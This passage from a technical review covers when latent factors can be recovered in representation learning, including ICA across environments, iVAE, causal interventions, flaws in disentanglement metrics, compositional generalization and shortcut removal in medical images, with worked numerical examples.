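In short, x = Ms, where the columns of M are (2, 1) and (1, 1). An engineer has the recordings but knows neither M nor the voices. On Monday both voices have variance 1. On Tuesday the second person talks twice as loudly, which raises that voice's variance to 4. The recordings then have these covariance matrices, where D has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

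| Day | Variances of the voices | Formula | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 and 1 | Σ₁ = MMᵀ | (5, 3) and (3, 2) |
| Tuesday | 1 and 4 | Σ₂ = MDMᵀ | (8, 6) and (6, 5) |

The second day removes the rotation as follows:

1. Monday's matrix allows any rotation R, because (MR)(MR)ᵀ = MRRᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ.
2. The same MR also has to explain Tuesday's recordings with two independent voices. If D′ contains their variances, then MRD′RᵀMᵀ = MDMᵀ, so RD′Rᵀ = D.
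3. D stretches the two axes by different amounts. The equation therefore holds only if R maps axes onto axes, which means that R can swap the voices or flip their signs but cannot mix them.

The engineer can also compute M directly from the matrix Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹, which equals MDM⁻¹ and has rows (−2, 6) and (−3, 7). This matrix multiplies (2, 1) by 1 and (1, 1) by 4, so these columns of M are its eigenvectors, the vectors it scales without turning. Eigenvectors have no fixed length, sign or order, so the engineer recovers the voices up to scale, sign and order.

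The volumes of the two voices have to change by different ratios. If both people had doubled their volume, Σ₂ would be 4Σ₁, every direction would be an eigenvector, and Tuesday's data would not help separate the voices. The method uses only covariances, so it works even for Gaussian signals, which linear ICA cannot separate.

### An observed side variable

Comparing environments also helps when the mixing is nonlinear, if the same function turns factors into pixels in all of them. Take the disc with size s₁ and brightness s₂, both standard Gaussians, and add an environment in which brightness has variance 4. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probability densities of picture x in the two environments. The unknown function changes both densities by the same amount at each picture, so its effect cancels in the ratio:

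log (p₂(x)/p₁(x)) = ⅜s₂² − log 2.

Whatever the size of the disc, a picture with s₂ = 2 is 2.2 times as common in the second environment as in the first, and a picture with s₂ = 0 is half as common. The ratio of these frequencies therefore shows how far the brightness is from average, even without brightness labels.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) turn this idea into a general theorem in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Their method, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, needs an observed side variable u for every example, such as a class label or a time stamp. The main assumptions are:

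- The factors are independent among examples with the same u.
- One invertible function produces the data for every value of u, perhaps with added noise.
- Each factor's distribution belongs to a standard family, the exponential family, and u changes k of its parameters.
- With n factors, there are nk + 1 values of u whose effects on the parameters are sufficiently different.

Separating two Gaussian factors requires three values of u if only their variances change, and five if their means change too. To prove the theorem, Khemakhem and colleagues subtract the log-density at one value of u from the log-density at each of the other values, which cancels the unknown function. The action-conditioned JEPA described earlier relies on the same cancellation, with actions as the side variable.

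The remaining equations are linear and relate functions of the true factors to functions of the learned coordinates. If only variances change, these functions are squares. The square of a mixed coordinate such as (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is ½s₁² + ½s₂² + s₁s₂, and the product s₁s₂ cannot appear in an equation that contains only squares. The equations therefore exclude mixing and give the coordinatewise grade of identifiability.

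If only the means of Gaussian factors change, the functions are the factors themselves. The equations then allow mixtures such as (s₁ + s₂)/√2, so the factors can still be rotated. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes such an iVAE, with changing means and a fixed variance. This model needs a further assumption, such as sparse shifts, in which each change of conditions affects only a few factors. If one drug shifts only s₁ and another shifts only s₂, a 45-degree rotation would make each drug shift both coordinates, so a preference for sparse shifts excludes the rotation.

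The side variable u can be time. Khemakhem and colleagues generated artificial time series from five factors whose distributions changed between 40 segments, and used the segment number as u. The average correlation between the learned and true factors was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors.

Time-contrastive learning, an older method with an identifiability proof, trains a network to classify observations by segment. In theory, perfect classification requires the network to learn the factors' log-densities. But Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, and the network used this shortcut to classify accurately without separating the factors. The iVAE avoided this failure because it has to model the whole distribution of the data.

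### Pairs that share some factors

Neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few factors. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) show in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that the impossibility theorem need not apply to such pairs, even if nobody knows which factors changed. In their model, the first picture of each pair comes from independent factors, and the second comes from the same factors after k of them have taken new random values.

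Suppose the factors are size, brightness and position. Some pairs keep size and brightness fixed, so the coordinates that stay fixed in these pairs cannot depend on position. Other pairs keep size and position fixed, so the coordinates that stay fixed in those cannot depend on brightness. A coordinate that stays fixed in both kinds of pair can depend only on size. This argument works for every factor only if each factor is sometimes the only one that two randomly chosen pairs both keep fixed. If size and brightness always changed together, the pairs would not separate them.

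The theorem gives the coordinatewise grade, but it assumes a known k, unlimited data and a smooth invertible function from factors to pictures. The practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which factors changed. It measures the KL divergence between the encoder's clouds for the two pictures in each coordinate, and treats a coordinate as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the midpoint is 2.1, so the first two coordinates count as shared. The method then averages the two clouds in each shared coordinate, which gives both pictures the same value there.

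Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of pictures with 9,000 trained on single pictures. The adaptive models separated the factors better on all five data sets, and results improved when fewer factors changed between the two pictures in a pair. The reconstruction loss on pairs also helped select good models without labels, but the losses of the unsupervised models could not be used this way.

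More information did not always help. When the researchers specified only one of several factors that had changed, an older method performed worse because it treated all the other factors as shared.

### Augmentations separate only the unchanged block

Augmentations of a picture also produce pairs, but they may never affect some factors, such as the kind of object. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the unchanged factors content and the others style. They allow factors to be correlated and content to influence style. The encoder g minimizes

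E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the altered picture and H is the entropy of the representation, whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Darmois' percentile construction, applied to the content factors, gives coordinates spread evenly over the whole range. These have the highest possible entropy and are the same for both views, so they reach the lowest possible loss.
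2. Any other encoder with the same loss must also give both views the same representation. It cannot depend on style, because every style factor has some chance of changing.
3. It must also be spread evenly, and a smooth function of the content can achieve this only if it is invertible, so the encoder keeps all the content.

This is the blockwise grade, so the representation may still mix the content factors with one another, as Darmois' construction can do.

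With artificial data, the learned representation explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variance in content. It explained 7 per cent of the variance in style when all factors were independent, but 80 per cent when content influenced style. Part of that 80 per cent is unavoidable, because style can then be partly predicted from content.

The results on computer-drawn objects were less tidy. The table shows how well the object's class and three hues could be read from the representation, where 1 is perfect and 0.14 is chance for the seven classes:

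| Difference between the views | Class | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Recolouring | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and recolouring | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Positions changed before drawing | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

With crops alone, the network relied on the colour shortcut described earlier and learned nothing about the class. The last row is a closer test of the theorem, because the researchers changed the factors themselves and redrew the picture. Both views shared all three hues, so an encoder at the global minimum should have kept them all. The trained encoder kept the background hue, lost much of the object's hue and lost the spotlight's hue entirely. Training can therefore drop content even when keeping it would lower the loss.

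### Interventions on factors that cause one another

Models that assume independent factors are a poor fit for systems in which one factor influences another, such as the genes in a cell. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the factors and the graph of influences among them, usually from experiments. In *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish several kinds of intervention. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a factor's causes, though the factor may still vary at random. A soft intervention changes how the factor depends on its causes but need not remove that dependence.

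An example from Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, shows why experiments have to reach every factor. Here s₂ lowers s₁, and n₁ is independent noise:

s₁ = −s₂ + n₁

x₁ = −2s₁ + 2s₂

x₂ = 2s₁ − s₂

Suppose an experiment reduces the variance of s₂ from 1 to ¼, but nobody intervenes on s₁. Substituting the first equation into the others gives x₁ = 4s₂ − 2n₁ and x₂ = −3s₂ + 2n₁. A model with two independent factors, n₁ and s₂, therefore fits both environments perfectly. The method for the two microphones would return n₁ and s₂, although n₁ = s₁ + s₂ is a mixture of the true factors.

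A perfect intervention on s₁ exposes the error because it stops s₂ from acting through s₁, which changes the weights of s₂ in the two measurements from (4, −3) to (2, −1). The independent model cannot explain this change because it has no link to cut. Squires and colleagues prove that if both the influences and the mixing are linear, one perfect intervention per factor is enough, and in the worst case necessary.

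The proof compares inverse covariance matrices. In the microphone example, Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₂⁻¹ has the rows (0.75, −1.5) and (−1.5, 3), which is 0.75 times the outer product of the vector (1, −2) with itself. The entries of this vector are the coefficients that recover the changed voice up to sign, since x₁ − 2x₂ = −s₂. The difference between the matrices always has a single such direction when the intervention is on a factor without causes, and two when the factor has causes.

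The number of experiments depends mainly on the mixing function:

| Mixing | Interventions on each factor | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One perfect | Every factor, up to order and scale, and the graph |
| Linear | One soft | Each factor mixed with its direct and indirect causes |
| Any smooth invertible function | Two different perfect ones | Every factor, up to order and an invertible function, and the graph |

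Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove all three results in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* without assuming any particular form for the influences among factors. For the last result, they also use data collected without an intervention.

Two interventions on the same factor help with nonlinear mixing because the density ratio between them depends only on that factor. Suppose one experiment gives a factor s a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and another changes the mean to 1. For any picture, the log of the ratio is s − ½, so comparing the experiments reveals s. Shifting the mean is enough, unlike in the iVAE, because only one factor's mean shifts at a time. If one experiment has no intervention, the ratio also depends on the causes of s.

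von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) had already proved a similar result in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, for researchers who know which two experiments changed the same factor. Varici and colleagues removed that requirement. With only two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues need just one perfect intervention on each, plus data without an intervention, as long as the distributions do not happen to match in one special way.

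Soft interventions rule out fewer solutions because a model can replace the factors with their independent noise terms, as in the example with n₁. If an intervention changes only the noise, a model that uses the noise terms explains it equally well.

Other results relax different assumptions:

- *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per factor can be enough even when there are more factors than measurements. This requires non-Gaussian data, because covariances alone do not determine the answer.
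- Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the graph without knowing the number of factors, using at most one intervention on each. According to Varici and colleagues, this works for a restricted class of graphs and does not recover the factors themselves.
- *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the graph without knowing which experiments changed the same factor. The influences among factors must not be linear in every environment.

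*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) drops the requirement that each experiment change a single factor. It requires at least as many environments as factors, sufficiently varied changes, and at most one Gaussian noise term. The data then determine the graph, but a factor can remain mixed with any cause that also directly influences everything the factor influences. If the only influence in a system is that of s₂ on s₁, the coordinate for s₁ may therefore still contain some of s₂.

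### Many tasks that each use few factors

Labels for different tasks can replace experiments. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) assumes independent factors and many tasks, each of which depends on a few of them. If one task depends on size and brightness, and another on size and position, size is the only factor they share. This is the same reasoning as for the shared pairs, with tasks in place of pictures. If the sets of factors vary enough between tasks, and the model uses as few coordinates as possible for each task, it achieves the coordinatewise grade with unlimited data.

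In practice, each task has its own linear classifier on a shared representation, with an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights. This penalty discourages rotation, as it does in a sparse autoencoder, because after a rotation a task that needs only size would have to use two weights instead of one. A second penalty encourages the tasks to reuse the same coordinates, so the model doesn't store several copies of a factor. Extra tasks also helped against reasoning shortcuts, but there they ruled out wrong names for concepts rather than mixed coordinates.

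### Classifiers and language models

An ordinary classifier can recover the factors too, but only up to a linear map. Its last layer gives class y the probability

P(y | x) ∝ exp(w_y · h(x) + b_y),

where h(x) is the representation and w_y and b_y belong to the class. Suppose that each class forms a Gaussian cluster of factor values, with its own centre m_y and variance 1 in every direction. Then:

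1. The true log-odds of class y against class 0 are (m_y − m₀) · s plus a constant.
2. The classifier's log-odds are (w_y − w₀) · h(x) plus a constant. At the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, these equal the true log-odds.
3. With d factors, d coordinates and d + 1 classes whose centres differ in every direction, this gives d independent equations. Their solution is h(x) = As + c for some invertible matrix A.

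The data cannot determine A, because a change in the weights can undo any invertible change of the representation. This is the same exception as in the iVAE, because here the class label is a side variable that changes only the means. Two factors need at least three classes, since two classes, such as cows and camels, give only one equation, which determines one weighted sum of the factors and leaves the rest of the representation free.

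*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger et al., 2025) proves a version of this result for clusters on a sphere.

A language model's last layer usually has the same form, but it predicts the next token instead of the class. Suppose two models of the same width give every token the same probability in every context. If the differences between the tokens' weight vectors span the representation space, the same equations show that one model's final representation is a linear function of the other's. This condition is easy to meet when the vocabulary is far larger than the representation's dimension.

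This proves only that the two models agree. Proving that they have also learned the factors behind the text would require the true log-odds of the next token to be linear in those factors. Even then, a factor would correspond to a direction in the last layer rather than to a single neuron, and the earlier layers could be organized in any way. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that concepts are roughly linear in the last layer, and apply their method to language model outputs to look for individual causal factors.

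### How far the proofs reach

Some of the assumptions can fail undetected. For any two invertible covariance matrices, some matrix M makes the recovered voices uncorrelated on both days. The engineer with the microphones therefore gets an answer even if the true voices are correlated, and cannot tell from the recordings that it is wrong. A third day provides a check, because the same M should make the recovered voices uncorrelated on that day too. Squires and colleagues propose a similar test for interventions, based on the number of directions in which the inverse covariance changes.

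A wrong solution can pass such a check. In the example with n₁ and s₂, the wrong solution fits any number of environments as long as only the variances of n₁ and s₂ change. Some methods avoid part of the problem by assuming more from the start. For instance, *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) assumes that the graph and the intervention targets are known.

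Most of the theorems also assume infinite data. In the microphone example, suppose the engineer has 1,000 independent Gaussian samples per day. With variances of 1 and 4 on Tuesday, the typical error in the recovered directions, measured in the space of the voices, is about 1 to 3 degrees. With variances of 1 and 1.1, the error is roughly 25 degrees, and reducing it to 2.5 degrees would take about 100 times as much data. Both cases would be equally identifiable with infinite data.

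Neural networks must also be trained to the global optimum. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists this among the requirements of the iVAE's guarantee, along with unlimited data, an infinitely flexible model, and an encoder that can represent the exact posterior. The lost spotlight hue shows how much can go wrong when training falls short. The iVAE's proof for discrete data also contained an error, and Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew that claim after publication, although their experiments suggest it may be true.

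Tests with known factors mostly use artificial data. von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their result for two factors on 50 artificial systems, each with only two observed variables. The model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted new data best, and only that model approximately recovered the factors. Locatello and colleagues included real photographs of a robotic arm, but they paired them using the known factors, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on unedited video.

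When the factors are unknown, researchers must rely on indirect evidence. Khemakhem and colleagues used the iVAE to infer from brain scans which regions around the hippocampus influence one another. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, but both could be indirect effects. Time-contrastive learning also inferred impossible links, and those could not be explained as indirect effects. Squires and colleagues illustrated their method on gene activity in single cells.

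Fumero and colleagues tested their method on six real benchmarks, where they could measure prediction accuracy but not disentanglement. They say their theorem's assumptions are probably false for such data, and that a single set of true factors may not exist.

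## How is separation measured, and does it improve predictions?

To score how well a model separates the factors, researchers need the true value of every factor for a set of test examples. They have them for computer-drawn pictures but rarely for photographs or text. Even with these values, the standard scores can be badly wrong when the factors are correlated.

### Three scores

Let s₁, …, s_d be the true factors and z₁, …, z_m the learned coordinates. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a coordinate of its own and averages the strength of the correlations, using the pairing π with the highest average:

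MCC = (1/d) · max_π Σᵢ |corr(sᵢ, z_π(i))|.

The DCI score has three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe learns to predict every factor from all the coordinates, and Rᵢⱼ records how important coordinate i is for predicting factor j. Let pᵢⱼ be factor j's share of coordinate i's total importance. The disentanglement of coordinate i is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log d, where H(pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ.

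A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that gives important coordinates more weight. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, to measure how far it depends on a single coordinate. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy in predicting the factors.

The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor, here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎:

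MIG = (1/d) Σⱼ [I(z₍₁₎; sⱼ) − I(z₍₂₎; sⱼ)] / H(sⱼ).

Many papers instead report R², the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the coordinates explains. With a linear regression, R² is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the factors, so it can only test for the linear grade of identifiability. Mueller and colleagues explain that perfect DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) together imply the coordinatewise grade. The linear grade needs only perfect informativeness and perfect explicitness, a fourth score that is high when a simple probe is enough to predict the factors.

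Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. Twenty-five relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

### How correlation misleads them

Take two factors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and two coordinates that mix them two to one in opposite order:

z₁ = s₁ + 0.5s₂

z₂ = 0.5s₁ + s₂

The covariance of z₁ and s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and the variance of z₁ is 1 + 0.25 + 0.8 = 2.05. Their correlation is therefore 1.4/√2.05, or 0.98. The same holds for z₂ and s₂, so the MCC is 0.98 even though both coordinates are mixed. With independent factors, the same mixture would give an MCC of 1/√1.25, or 0.89.

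DCI gives a very different result. A linear probe recovers s₁ as 1.33z₁ − 0.67z₂ and s₂ as 1.33z₂ − 0.67z₁. Two thirds of each coordinate's importance is for predicting one factor and one third is for predicting the other, so the disentanglement score is only 0.08, whatever the correlation.

MIG can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a perfect representation a low score. Suppose that half the pictures show cows, half have grass backgrounds, and the animal appears against its usual background in 95 per cent of them. If one coordinate encodes the animal and another encodes the background, the first carries 1 bit about the animal. The second still carries 0.71 bits, because the background predicts the animal well. The gap is therefore 0.29, whereas it would be 1 if the factors were independent.

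Almudévar and Ortega propose two scores that avoid this error. Minimality is the share of a coordinate's information that concerns its factor, I(z; s)/I(z; x), and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the coordinate carries, I(z; s)/I(s; x). Both are 1 for the perfect representation of cows and backgrounds. They also want a fixed mixture to score higher as the factors become more dependent, since a coordinate that mixes two nearly identical factors is still mostly about either one. Joshi and colleagues count this behaviour as an error in MCC. Whether a score should behave this way depends on what it is for. The mixture does little harm to predictions if the correlation will last, but if the correlation may break, a score that rises with it hides the risk to predictions.

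### Testing the scores themselves

Joshi and colleagues drew true factors at random and computed representations from them with known formulas instead of training encoders, so they knew in advance how well each one separated the factors. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. They varied the dependence among the factors, the kind of mixing, and the numbers of coordinates and samples, and found four kinds of failure.

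The first is the effect of correlation between factors. They prove that MCC approaches 1 for a mixed representation like the one above as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 for a perfect representation when the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99. The disentanglement score fell almost to zero even for moderate mixing, so it could not tell a representation that had kept all the information from one that had kept none. They call this a false negative, but that is true only if linear recovery is good enough for the purpose.

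MCC also does not fall when factors are lost. When a representation kept one factor out of ten, MCC was still 1, because it is calculated only from the pairs that can be formed. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors lost. The paper's results for DCI disagree. Its proof shows that disentanglement stays at 1 with unlimited data, but in the experiment disentanglement declined steadily. Reporting informativeness as well would reveal the loss.

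However, a representation can drop a factor without losing information if the factors it keeps determine the missing one. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, so a representation that keeps current and resistance can drop voltage. None of the scores accounted for this redundancy among three factors, though R² and disentanglement did account for redundancy when one factor was a function of a single other factor.

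The third problem is that when there are more coordinates than factors, as in a sparse autoencoder, the disentanglement score can rise even if the factors stay just as mixed. For a linear mixture, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to 0.80 with ten times as many. MCC can instead be too low. If a representation stores an angle as its sine and cosine, its MCC is lower because neither coordinate alone matches the angle, even though the two together determine it exactly.

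Finally, random coordinates can score well when there are few samples. With enough candidates, some will correlate with a factor by chance, and MCC picks the best match. The paper estimates the score of pure noise as at least about √(2 ln m/n) for m coordinates and n samples, and compares this with what it observed:

| Coordinates per sample | Observed MCC of random coordinates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
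| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

R² stayed near zero throughout, and disentanglement rose moderately. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable above 0.1 coordinates per sample, and warn that studies of language models often exceed this. But their formula does not support the ratio as a general rule, because the number of samples matters far more. The estimates in the table are for ten coordinates and only 10 to 100 samples. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, the ratio is again 0.5, but the formula gives 0.05. They also recommend computing the same score for an equal number of random coordinates and reporting it next to the real one, which works whether or not the ratio holds as a general rule.

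### When the factors are unknown

All these scores, including minimality and sufficiency, require knowing the true factors. Without labels, researchers can compare separate training runs for agreement, as they do with sparse autoencoders, but all the runs may be wrong in the same way.

Labels for two factors are enough to test whether one leaks into the part of the representation meant for the other. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, do this for a disease and a confounder, a property such as the patient's sex that is correlated with the disease in the training data. They try to predict the confounder from the coordinates reserved for the disease. The test images must contain all four combinations of disease and confounder equally often, because otherwise the confounder could be predicted from the disease alone. Accuracy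 near 50 per cent then means little has leaked. The test cannot detect leakage from factors without labels.

Researchers can also measure the benefits that separation is supposed to bring. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three image data sets and found that sufficiency tracked how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from one coordinate and 1,000 examples. This relationship held when the factors were correlated, whereas the older scores' link to accuracy weakened sharply. The result makes sufficiency a useful score but is weak evidence that separation helps, because predicting a factor from one coordinate is almost what sufficiency measures.

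### New combinations of familiar factors

A stronger test is whether a model can handle combinations that never occurred in training. A model with separate coordinates for shape and position should, in principle, handle a square on the right after seeing squares on the left and hearts on the right. Early results were encouraging. In one of the first such tests, *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) left handwritten digits such as thick 7s out of training, and the model could still reconstruct them.

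That test did not compare separated models with mixed ones, so the separation may not have been the cause. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made the comparison. They trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs to reconstruct computer-drawn pictures, and left out more and more of the combinations:

- In the easiest test they left out one small block, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. All the models passed, whatever their disentanglement score.
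- In a harder test they left out every square on the right half of the picture. All the models failed. The mixed ones tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more separated ones drew another shape that they had seen there.
- In the hardest test no object of any shape appeared on the right. All the models failed again.

They also trained a decoder with the true factors as input. It too failed to draw the missing squares, so a perfectly separated representation did not make the decoder combine the factors correctly.

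The encoder can fail as well. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained models that separated the factors almost perfectly on the training combinations. Given a left-out combination, the encoder often placed it among combinations it already knew, so the representation separated the factors only for combinations seen in training. The errors mostly involved shape, and less often position or colour. This may be why Träuble and colleagues saw a model place unfamiliar combinations correctly, since those combinations involved only size and angle.

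In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested how well models predict factors from pictures, rather than how well they draw pictures. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, some of which used labels, and tested them on pictures with new factor values or new combinations of values. Performance dropped for every kind of method, most of all on photographs of a robotic arm, although it dropped little for new combinations on some of the simpler data sets. When one factor took a value outside the training range, the models predicted a value closer to the training average, but they usually still predicted the other factors correctly.

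Models trained to separate the factors did no better than ordinary supervised networks, and often did worse. Among the separated models, higher disentanglement scores were associated with better predictions (a correlation of 0.63), but separation may not be the cause, because a better encoder could raise both. When Schott and colleagues gave the final predictor the true factors, it explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in every test. So a representation that stayed separated on new pictures would solve the problem, but none of the methods produced one.

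Later work mostly agrees. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reported that classifiers that were accurate on a random test set often did no better than chance on new combinations of shape and size. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) found that models which represent each object separately still struggled to combine a shape with a new rotation. They succeeded when the rotation rearranged familiar local details instead of creating new ones. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) still described the link between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear, and concentrated on factors that interact.

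### Directions instead of coordinates

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines what a representation must look like if a model succeeds on combinations of concepts it wasn't trained on. The paper considers yes-or-no concepts and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on some of the combinations. The classifier must get every combination right, and its probabilities must not depend on which permitted set of combinations it was trained on. The paper proves that each representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts must move it in perpendicular directions.

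This condition does not require one coordinate per concept. Let a be 1 for a cow and b be 1 for grass, and train a classifier on every combination except a camel on grass. Long training with the usual loss tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, which can be worked out for three representations:

| | (a, b) | (a + b, a − b) | (a + 0.5b, 0.5a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
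| Camel on sand | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cow on sand | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Learned rule for "cow" | z₁ > 0.5 | z₁ + z₂ > 1 | z₁ + 0.5z₂ > 0.625 |
| Camel on grass (new) | (0, 1): camel | (1, −1): camel | (0.5, 1): cow |

The second representation mixes both factors in both coordinates, but the classifier still labels the new picture correctly because the animal and the background change the representation in perpendicular directions. In the third, the two directions are only 37 degrees apart, and the classifier mistakes the camel for a cow. Both mixtures keep all the information. Scores based on single coordinates therefore penalize a harmless rotation as well as a harmful mixture, which may help explain why they predict generalization so poorly.

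Uselis and colleagues found that the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO partly meet the condition, and that models closer to meeting it did better on unseen combinations. This is again a correlation, and the theorem's requirement of identical probabilities is an idealization. *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) likewise leaves large encoders unchanged and looks for better ways to read new combinations from them.

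### Shortcuts in medical images

Separation might also help when a confounder is known in advance. Müller and Berens tested this on three data sets:

| Images | Task | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
| Retinal scans | Drusen, deposits under the retina | An artificial image filter |

The training images were selected so that task and confounder matched in 95 per cent of them. The hardest test set reversed the correlation. The encoder produced four numbers, two for the task and two for the confounder, and most methods penalized dependence between the two pairs. One method penalized distance correlation, another an estimate of mutual information, and a third the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of the two pairs. An adversarial method instead removed the confounder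 from a single shared representation. Rebalancing, the simplest alternative, showed the network the rare combinations more often.

The table gives the results on the reversed test set as AUROC, the chance in per cent that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
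| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 |

On the digits and the X-rays, rebalancing alone came within one point of the best result. Separation added much only on the retinal scans, where the confounder was artificial and the rebalanced networks varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 9 points). Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with separation works best, but for the one natural medical confounder they tested, rebalancing alone did as well.

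Distance correlation helped little on the X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data. One likely reason is that, as Funke and colleagues described, independent coordinates cannot represent two correlated factors without losing information. Rebalancing avoids this problem by removing the correlation. However, the mutual information method did well without rebalancing, so this cannot be the whole explanation. That method took 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared with one minute for rebalancing and three for distance correlation with rebalancing.

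The leakage test shows a clearer difference. A simple classifier could still predict the confounder from the task coordinates of the rebalanced networks, with 84 per cent accuracy for the digits, 67 per cent for the X-rays and 80 per cent for the retinal scans. With both distance correlation and rebalancing, accuracy was 52, 54 and 55 per cent. The rebalanced networks made good predictions from representations that still contained the confounder, much as retraining the last layer can correct a network without changing its features. Removing the confounder matters more if someone will reuse the representation for another task, or if the representation must not reveal a patient's sex.

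How much each method helped depended on how strongly the task and confounder were correlated. On the digits, none helped substantially until the two matched in more than 85 per cent of the training images. At 98 per cent, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. Correlations this strong occur in practice. In one widely used collection of chest X-rays, almost all the COVID-19 cases came from a single source. Rebalancing and separation both require a label for the confounder, and a network that can no longer use one shortcut may learn another that nobody has labelled.
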